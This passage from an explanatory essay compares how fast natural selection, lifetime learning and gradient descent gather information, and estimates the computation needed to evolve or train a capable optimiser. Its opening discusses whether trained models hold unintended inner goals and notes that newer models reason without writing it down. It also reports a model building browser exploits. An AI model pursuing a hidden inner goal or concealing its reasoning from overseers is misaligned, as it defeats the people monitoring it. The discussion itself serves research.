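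The difficulty seems to be general. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The report summarises experience rather than experimental results. It is some evidence that training does not reliably instil the intended goal, but it doesn't show that the model has a different stable goal instead.

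In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The evidence since then is compatible with both judgements. None of the studies above found a stable, unintended inner objective in a production model, but their methods might have missed one. Researchers still rely heavily on what models write, and Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

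## How fast selection gathers information and how fast its products learn

An inner optimiser can differ from the process that produced it in both speed and goal. Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to calculate how much selection can achieve in one generation. Their answers matter to a dispute about AI, because some people expect AI systems to improve suddenly, as humans did once they began to learn much faster than their genes could change.

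### How selection puts information into a genome

Without selection, two variants of a gene might be equally likely to take over. If selection ensures that the better one does, the genome gains one bit of information about what works in that environment. This is the measure of optimisation power again, with chance as the baseline. Since DNA has four possible letters, fixing one letter gains 2 bits and fixing ten gains 20.

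Often selection only shifts the odds. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, handle this case by comparing the probability of each outcome with selection (ψ) and without it (φ):

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

If selection raises the better variant's chance from 50% to 75%, D is 0.75 × log₂1.5 + 0.25 × log₂0.5, or about 0.19 bits. If it raises the chance to 100%, D is 1 bit. By this measure, therefore, a genome contains a lot of information if evolution would produce much the same sequence again under the same conditions.

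*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) instead counts information in observable traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species with an even mixture of blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights around the same average also adds one bit.

### The early speed limits

The number of offspring limits what selection can do. If each pair has N offspring and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the N survive to reproduce. Even if all the survivors carry the favoured trait, its share can grow by a factor of at most N/2 in a generation. Worden's limit, first published in 1995, is therefore

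log₂(N/2) bits per generation

If each pair has two offspring, both have to survive to maintain the population, so selection can do nothing. Four offspring allow 1 bit, and sixteen, the example in Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, allow 3 bits. This total covers all of a species' traits. The limit applies to the long-term average, so a species can exceed it for a while. For instance, if moles had lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, a few mutations could bring back this complicated organ, because its instructions would still be in the genome.

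*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) gives an earlier, lower estimate. It showed that the rate at which selection accumulates information is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces a worse one. Kimura put this loss at 0.199, which works out at about 0.29 bits per generation, and estimated from this that animals had gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

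Most individual changes add information much more slowly than either figure. The variant for long legs in the earlier wolf example took 193 generations to go from a frequency of 1% to 99%. By Kimura's measure that is about 6.6 bits, or 0.034 bits per generation. Worden gets a similar figure for a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages, each with a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation.

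The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a related argument in 1957, based on the number of deaths that selection needs to replace one variant with another. He assumed that at most about 10% of deaths could contribute to this and concluded that a species could complete one replacement every 300 generations. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, tested the 10% assumption on survival data for 517 genotypes of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. In all eight growing conditions, much more than 10% of deaths contributed to adaptation. The plants were not growing in natural conditions, so the results don't provide a new limit for wild populations. Matheson and colleagues conclude that there is no general formula for this kind of speed limit, because it depends on the stages of the life cycle at which selection and crowding act.

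### An estimate for the human line

If the human line split from the chimpanzee line 7 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 280,000 generations since the split. With four offspring per pair, Worden's limit allows at most 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, about the size of 6,000 words of plain text. Even under more generous assumptions of 10 million years, 20-year generations and eight offspring per pair, the limit is one million bits, less than a five-thousandth of what the genome could hold.

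Only part of this information can have gone into the brain, because selection was also changing hips, teeth, skin and the immune system. Worden supposes, for illustration, that the brain gets a tenth of a bit per generation. The human line would then have added 28,000 bits of brain design since the split. By the same reasoning, Worden estimates that animal brains gained at most 10 million bits over about 100 million generations, so the human addition would be about 0.3% of the total. Worden concludes that the human brain is mostly a larger version of other primate brains, with very little new design.

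If the limit holds, it counts against theories in which humans evolved a large amount of detailed new circuitry. But a few bits can have large effects, so the limit is compatible with the human brain being able to do much more than a chimpanzee's. For example, a mutation that made certain cells divide one more time during development could double their number. The limit also doesn't apply to what people learn after birth.

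Worden also uses the limit, less convincingly, against a proposal by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues that the core of human language appeared in a single event within the past 200,000 years. Worden supposes that the event needed 24 bits of new design and that the breeding population was about 2¹³ people, and gets odds of 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. Worden would dismiss any theory that needs an event with odds below one in a billion, but 1 in 2,000 is far above that threshold. If each generation were a fresh chance, the event would be likely to happen within 8,000 generations.

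### MacKay's much faster rate

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which selection can gather information far faster. Each genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also mix their genes.

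Suppose G is 10,000 and each site starts out good or bad at random. Individuals then have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the lower half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 sites. Mating shuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. Without mating, a few of the best lineages soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations.

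By the formula for D, gaining 40 good sites by raising every site's chance of being good from 50% to 50.4% yields only about half a bit in total, not 40 bits. But the population can get nearly all its sites right within a few hundred generations, which yields about 10,000 bits, so the average is still tens of bits per generation.

For a genome with 100 million bits, MacKay's rate would be up to about 10,000 bits per generation. Worden calls this irrelevant to any real species, mainly because MacKay assumes that fitness is a sum. How a protein folds depends on how its parts fit together, so a protein that loses one good site and gains another elsewhere will not work equally well. Many processes in a cell are also chains of reactions in which every enzyme has to work. Fitness is then more like a product, which is zero if any term is zero. Worden adds that good variants have to arise before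 they can spread.

This objection is strong for proteins and for organs whose parts are useless separately, but it doesn't apply to everything. If each good site multiplies fitness by 1.01, fitness is a product, but selection still favours every good site whatever the others are. Many traits also depend on a large number of genes with small effects, which is fairly close to MacKay's assumption.

Worden also argues that mixing genes might help new traits to appear but could not help them to spread. That is true of a single trait, but the ten stages in Worden's example take 1,300 generations only because they happen one after another. If each were useful without the others, all ten could spread at the same time in about 130 generations, and mating would bring them together in the same individuals.

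### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on how the genes combine to produce fitness:

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

- ΔD is the information gained in one generation. D compares the probabilities of all the possible states of the population with and without selection.
- N is the size of the population. (In Worden's formula, N was the number of offspring per pair.)
- k is 1 if each individual has one parent and 2 if it has two parents that both went through selection.
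- C measures how much fitness varies in the population. If a genotype makes up a share x of the population and its fitness is w times the average, it contributes x × w × log₂w, and C is the sum of these contributions.
- The angle brackets mean an average over the states that the population might be in.

If half the population has a fitness of 1.1 and half has 0.9, C is about 0.0072 bits. If half has twice the average fitness and the other half leaves no offspring, C is 1 bit. With four offspring per pair, no genotype can have more than twice the average fitness, so C can't exceed 1 bit. So Worden's limit is in effect a limit on C, and the new bound is kN times as high.

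Population size matters because selection acts separately on each choice of parent. In a population of 10,000 where each individual has two parents, selection influences 20,000 choices per generation. Each choice can carry up to C bits, and different choices can favour different genes.

Selection comes close to this bound only when it is weak. In a population of 100, a new variant carried by one individual has a 1% chance of taking over without selection. To make its success certain, selection would have to let only that individual reproduce. C and the information gained would then both be log₂100, or 6.6 bits, so the population would gain only one bit per unit of C. Very weak selection improves the variant's chances only slightly, but it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of C. Strong selection is less efficient because it largely changes how fast a variant spreads, which leaves no lasting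 information if the outcome is the same.

With an effective population of 10,000, two parents and a C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues point out that at this rate selection could specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations, but that it probably didn't, because some selection was strong and some adaptations were later reversed. The table applies the different rates to the 280,000 generations assumed above.

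| Rate | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 10 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit, four offspring per pair | 1 | 35 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' bound, with their human figures | 600 | 21 megabytes |

The proof shows that about one bit per generation is not a general law. Worden had objected that MacKay counted information in genes rather than in observable traits, but the new bound covers both, since traits can't contain more information than the population's genes do. The proof doesn't show that real species come close to the bound. The true rate for the human line could lie anywhere in a very wide range, and the small estimate of how much new brain design evolved is no longer secure.

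Yudkowsky's estimate of how much information selection can maintain against mutation needs a similar correction, because simulations later contradicted it. As *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* explains, he had combined a rate of about one bit per generation with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per letter and concluded that mammals could maintain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits, although fitness hardly varied between individuals and each gene held less than a tenth of a bit.

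In *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, Baez (2017) derives a related result, that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. By either result, a population learns nothing if all its members are equally fit.

### Measuring the information in real organisms

A simple way to estimate how much information a genome holds is to count the DNA letters where a change would do harm and allow 2 bits for each. In humans, at least 7% of the genome's roughly 700 megabytes qualifies, which gives at least about 49 megabytes. Peck and Waxman (2025) show in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* that this method can fail badly when genes interact.

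In a standard model, a population starts with a random genome and improves by single mutations until no further mutation would help. If the genome's sites don't interact, about three-quarters of them have to change, and the final genome is the best one possible. If every site affects every other, a genome with 5 million sites stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further mutation would then do harm, so the counting method gives 10 million bits, even though almost the entire sequence is unchanged from the random starting genome.

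Peck and Waxman propose a measure called reproductive information. Suppose someone knows how well every possible type of organism would do in an environment. Reproductive information is how much their uncertainty about which type lives there falls when they also take natural selection into account. The measure can use observable traits instead of genes and can apply to groups as well as individuals. Applying it to a human brain would still require knowing how fit many possible brains would have been, which nobody knows.

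### Learning in a lifetime and in training

Pope compares learning in a lifetime with selection by conservatively assuming that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection makes one update in that time. But this is a ratio of updates, not bits, and nobody knows how many bits a typical brain update stores.

The comparison is fairest when the animal and the population face the same problem. The fruit flies bred for learning gained one bit in 45 minutes by learning which of two equally likely jellies to avoid. If half the copies of a gene in a population favoured one jelly and half the other, and each copy of the right version brought a 5% advantage, selection would need about 100 generations to bring that version to 99%. The flies would then be born knowing which jelly to avoid, whereas each learner has to find out for itself.

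Gradient descent gets a lot of feedback when it trains a network to predict text. Suppose the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8. Each token then supplies 3 bits of new information, and a batch of a million tokens supplies 3 million bits in one step. Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer gets much less feedback, and in this respect is closer to natural selection. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, however long it is, and only about 0.08 bits on average if 1% of attempts succeed.

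These figures aren't directly comparable to the 1 or 600 bits per generation, because they count what the network receives, and a training step keeps only a little of it. Much of the rest is detail, such as a character's name, that would not help with other text. Estimates for brains have the same problem, since a billion people who learn the same language have not learned a billion times as much as one. And a bit in the genome may matter more than a bit in memory if it improves how an animal learns. It seems safe to say that learning in a lifetime and gradient descent can both gather information much faster than natural selection, but not to say by what factor.

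### Whether human history predicts a jump in AI

Human abilities have grown enormously since farming began about 12,000 years ago. That is roughly 480 generations, so Worden's limit would allow fewer than 500 bits of new genetic information in that time. Even if the real figure is much higher, genetic change is unlikely to explain cities, writing and science. People who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities often compare it to this period. They argue that evolution produced a learner that soon gained abilities much faster than evolution could provide them, and that gradient descent may do the same.

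Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks:

1. In most species, lifetime learning is lost at death, and only the much slower genetic change carries over.
2. Human culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope's figures imply that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.
3. Once culture began to accumulate, human abilities could therefore grow very quickly without any sudden improvement in individual brains.
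4. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result. They put most of their computation into training one large model, which keeps what it learns.
5. AI training therefore has no similar store of wasted learning that a small change could suddenly release.

The factor of 100,000 is only a rough illustration, because it equates one brain update with one generation of selection. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, as long as culture changes much faster than genes do.

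Pope also considers training methods that do have an inner and an outer loop. One of them, MAML, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one, far below the factor of a billion in Pope's account of evolution. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or found their own training data, but expects this to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to test along the way.

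Critics dispute the first step. Other animals pass on a good deal without genes, through teaching, imitation and inherited structures such as beaver dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which should make imitation easier. If passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had ways to do it, it is odd that evolution left such a large gain unused. One answer is that none of these channels can carry general knowledge about the world without language. But language might have depended on a fairly small discovery that opened up many others. In that case, the human jump came from that discovery rather than from a build-up of wasted learning, and an AI system might make a similar one. The timing is also a problem, because people had language and culture for tens of thousands of years before they began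 to farm.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that AI systems that contribute to AI research resemble people who work out how to teach others, and that AI systems that look for new training data resemble people who prepare lessons for their children. Pope says these mechanisms caused the jump in human capabilities. Mowshowitz also asks why an inner optimiser would need billions of times more optimisation power than the outer one, when being better at the tasks that matter might be enough.

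Mowshowitz adds that human history must be some evidence. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would now think a jump in AI less likely, so the actual jump should make them think it more likely. This is right in principle, but the evidence could be very weak. Suppose a human jump had a 95% chance if fast inner learners generally cause jumps. If culture alone would have produced one 90% of the time even without that tendency, seeing the jump raises the odds that the tendency exists by a factor of only 1.06. If culture alone would have done so 10% of the time, the factor is 9.5. Pope is close to the 90% case, since he thinks culture explains the whole jump. The critics' doubts about what caused the human jump are a reason to choose a number in between.

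Pope's fourth step also fits some kinds of AI learning better than others. A language model's weights keep what it learns in training, but what it works out from its input is lost when the task ends unless someone saves it. Developers can save it by keeping notes for later copies of the model or by training on its successful reasoning. A large improvement in how well models reuse such material would be the nearest equivalent to the start of human culture. How abrupt that improvement would be depends on how much useful learning models now lose, and on whether developers find ways to keep it one at a time or all at once.

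## How much computation it takes to produce a capable optimiser

Bits measure what an outer optimiser has achieved, but the work it did is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A computer's speed is given in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An optimiser that handles one narrow task takes little computation to produce. It is much harder to estimate how much is needed for one that can handle a very wide range of tasks, as people can, because until recently natural selection had produced the only examples.

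### Small planners and learners

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed has 1.29 million weights. Suppose that each weight is used at all 100 squares in each of the three rounds of computation before a move, with one multiplication and one addition each time. Choosing a move then takes about 8 × 10⁸ FLOP. Calculating gradients roughly triples this during training, so the full run of 2 billion steps took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since some weights are used only once per move. The competition between paths, the part of the network that looks most like a comparison of options, was in place after 19 million steps, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

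A simple learner can take far less computation to produce. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks trained for 30,000 lifetimes. If each lifetime had, for example, 100 pulls and the network had 10,000 weights, training would take about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which an ordinary graphics card can do in less than a second.

More difficult games take more computation to learn. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that training AlphaStar, which plays only the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP. That is at least 20,000 times the Sokoban figure.

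### Rerunning evolution on a computer

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out one version of this argument roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human-level intelligence is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes.
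3. Computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant selection on a human timescale.
4. Engineers will therefore be able to produce human-level intelligence by running evolutionary algorithms.

To test the third premise, Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. They assumed 10¹⁹ living insects with 10⁵ neurons each, or 10²⁴ neurons in total, and multiplied by ten to include other animals. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, while more abstract models take as little as 1 and the most detailed take about 10¹⁰. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

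With the most detailed neuron models, this gives 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, the upper end of the paper's range. The most abstract models give 10³⁴, but the paper's lower end is 10³¹, a thousand times less than its own inputs imply. This discrepancy affects one of the paper's conclusions. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would reach about 10³¹, which is just about enough for the paper's lower figure but a thousand times too low for the corrected one.

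Cotra made a separate estimate while forecasting when "transformative" AI, with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, might become affordable. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over that time was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at once. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

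The two results are easy to confuse because Shulman and Bostrom give the speed a computer would need to finish in a year, while Cotra gives the total computation. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's range is equivalent to a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP with the corrected lower end. Cotra's figure is therefore close to Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for very simple neurons. Later summaries also differ from the originals. For example, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives the evolutionary figure as 10⁴⁵.

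Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, attribute that number, 10⁴⁵, to Ege Erdil, who started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy that physics requires for computation. Ahuja and Schmidt replace that minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, and get upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These are slightly below Cotra's estimate, but the inputs are too uncertain for a factor of two or five to matter much. The result also depends on how much of the sunlight is counted. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, all the sunlight of the past 600 million years could have powered more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so a bound near 10⁴⁰ must count only a very small share of it.

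| Estimate | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons, corrected | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Erdil, energy at the physical minimum | 10⁴⁵ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

### Why the figure could be too high or too low

An engineer could probably get the same result with much less computation than evolution used. Selection did not specifically favour intelligence, and a cleverer animal can lose out if its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as defences against parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can support, and that luck has a large effect on which animals reproduce. An engineer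 could use smaller populations and less noisy tests, and make the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and see no good way to narrow this down.

The main reason to think the figure is too low is that it covers brains but not the world they lived in. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) points out that a simulated neuron needs something to respond to, just as a program that learns Go needs a board. Sempere estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. One such world running for 10¹⁶ seconds would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. But a separate world for each of 10²¹ animals would take 5 × 10⁴⁸, and Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ for simulating the whole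 Earth at the level of molecules.

Simulating the environment could therefore take a trivial amount of computation or more than everything else. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely, and suggest one designed to reward abstract reasoning. That seems right, and games and mathematical problems are already environments of this type that take little computation to run. However, Ahuja and Schmidt point out that what evolution did is a different question from what it would take people to get a similar result with modern tools. An estimate for a small, specially designed world is no longer based on what happened on Earth.

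### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates rely on the argument's second premise, that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce human-level intelligence. But even if such intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because planets where intelligence failed to evolve have no observers of their own. Human existence may therefore be little evidence of how difficult humans were to produce.

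How little we can infer from it depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA)** tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
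- **The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA)** adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you see the room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then cancels this out, and the chances are equal.

Under SSA, if the group is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't favour either possibility. Under SIA, it strongly favours the possibility that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more people in our position. Even if all the other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepted SIA would still think it very unlikely.

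SIA would largely restore support for the second premise, but it is hard to accept such certainty from an argument based on so little evidence. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does. Those who reject SIA for this reason have to look for evidence in the details of evolutionary history.

### What other animals and timing can show

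The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened among human ancestors, but not that similar steps happened anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on branches that separated from ours long ago. Under SSA, this is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal does not take extraordinary luck.

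The evidence doesn't rule out a lucky step. Neurons could have been that step, since all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor. That ancestor could also have had some obscure gene that later made large brains possible. Octopus or crow brains might work in ways that evolution could not have extended any further. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

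The timing of evolution puts a limit on how many lucky steps it took. Shulman and Bostrom use a model by physicist Brandon Carter and economist Robin Hanson, in which a "hard step" is one that would typically take longer than a planet remains habitable. If n hard steps must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance per year, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ.

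Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80% of that time. If intelligence requires n hard steps, then among planets where it evolves at all, the share where it evolves this early is 0.8ⁿ. This is about 51% for three steps, 21% for seven, 1% for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred. The Earth's history is therefore compatible with a few very lucky steps, but not with luck at every stage. But Carter argued that the late arrival of intelligence is evidence against its being very easy to evolve, because it would then usually have appeared much sooner.

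Hard steps also tend to be spread fairly evenly over the time available, however difficult each one is. With seven of them, the typical gap would be several hundred million years. It is very unlikely that two fell within the roughly 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, but one could have. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how an easily evolved part of the brain might have developed alongside a crude version of another part, until a much better version of the second part appeared by luck. Because the crude version would have prepared the way, human abilities could have improved quickly from then on.

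If evolution was lucky, a simulation would need more computation, but not necessarily in proportion to the luck, because a simulated planet can stay habitable for as long as the simulation runs. With seven hard steps, running it ten times longer raises the chance of success by a factor of ten million, as long as that chance is still small. So if only one planet in 10²¹ succeeded, a simulation would need to run about a thousand times longer, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list a suggested correction for luck of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise it to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

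### The largest training runs

The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, and estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a higher New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-1, in 2018, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only a few times the estimate above for the Sokoban network. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, though a reply to that post points out that the largest may have taken more. Exact figures are scarce, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on the companies to publish them.

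Models of roughly this size are capable across many subjects and can pursue a goal through long sequences of actions. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a test in which an openly available model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. A generally capable optimiser therefore seems possible with about 10²⁷ FLOP of training or less.

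The largest training runs use about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 100 trillion times less than Cotra's figure for evolution. All the animals in Cotra's estimate, together performing 10²⁵ FLOP per second, would do that much computation in 100 seconds. The largest runs are much closer to the computation involved in one person's learning. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and the age of 32, so these runs equal about a thousand such lifetimes. In 2020 Cotra gave a probability of only 5% to the hypothesis that transformative AI would need about this much computation.

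Better methods partly explain why so little computation now achieves so much. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that researchers have made training about three times as efficient each year, much faster than Cotra expected. At that rate, training becomes about 700 times as efficient in six years, so matching a 10²⁷ FLOP run from 2026 would take about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of 2020. That is still eleven orders of magnitude below the figure for evolution.

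### Why the comparison is unfair to evolution

Training runs start with advantages that evolution lacked, most obviously human data. A language model learns from text written by people whose brains had already evolved and whose culture had accumulated over thousands of years. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ FLOP each, their brains performed up to 10³⁵ FLOP, 100 million times the largest training run. Only a small part of that thinking went into anything a model can read, but the model gets the results without repeating the computation.

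Learning from human text first can save reinforcement learning a great deal of searching. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and an untrained network chooses each token at random from 100,000. It will be right on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so reinforcement learning would almost never have a correct answer to reward. Even at one FLOP per attempt, finding the answer would take more computation than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. If learning from human text raises the chance of success to 1%, a few hundred attempts are enough for the network to start improving.

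Human designers also supply the network's architecture and training method. Epoch AI notes that figures for training computation cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. The designers' thinking also counts as search. If 10,000 researchers worked for ten years, their brains would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the final run. That is tiny compared with 10⁴¹, but only because evolution had already produced people who could do research.

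Gradients also save a large amount of computation. By the formula given earlier for blind mutation, a random change to a network with 10¹² weights makes only about one 2.5-millionth as much progress as a gradient step of the same length. Gradient descent could therefore reduce the computation needed for a network of that size by at least six orders of magnitude. This suggests that gradients could explain a large part of the gap, though probably not all of it. The figure is not a direct estimate for evolution, which changes genes rather than individual connections in the brain.

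The comparison with a human lifetime has the opposite problem, because the 10²⁴ FLOP leave out the evolutionary search that gave babies their methods of learning, and perhaps some innate expectations about objects, faces and language. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

### Systems that have only some of these advantages

Some systems are designed by people and trained by gradient descent, but without human data. The Sokoban network learned only from its score. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself, for about 200 human lifetimes of experience by Cotra's estimate. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go without example games, though its programmers supplied the rules and the procedure for searching through moves. Gradient descent can therefore produce skilled play, and sometimes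 an inner planner, without examples from people. But each of these systems trained in an environment that gave it unlimited practice and a clear score, and none learned to do much outside the games it trained on.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm that works on computer programs. It starts with an existing program, has a language model propose changes, tests each new version automatically and keeps the best ones. On about 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The selection loop uses no gradients, but the proposed changes are far from random because the language model has learned from human code. Avida's mutations were random, and many of its populations tried millions of variants without finding EQU.

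| | Human data | Gradients | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No | People, for perhaps 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Sokoban network | No | Yes | A planner for one game, for about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP or less |
| OpenAI Five | No | Yes | Skilled play in one game |
| AlphaStar | Yes, at first | Yes | Skilled play in one game, for about 10²³ FLOP |
| AlphaEvolve | In the model that proposes changes | Only in training that model | Better programs for problems with an automatic test |
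| Leading language models | Yes | Yes | Ability across many subjects, for about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP |

The table suggests that human data matters most for producing broad abilities. Gradients and a good design are enough for a narrow optimiser, and selection can work well without using gradients itself if a system already trained on human work proposes the candidates. But these systems also differ in their tasks, sizes and designs, so comparing them can't show how many orders of magnitude of computation each advantage saves. A cleaner test would be to train a large network in many varied environments with no human text and see how general its abilities became. Until someone does this at scale, producing a generally capable optimiser that learns without human data could take anywhere from slightly more computation than today's training runs to more than evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP.
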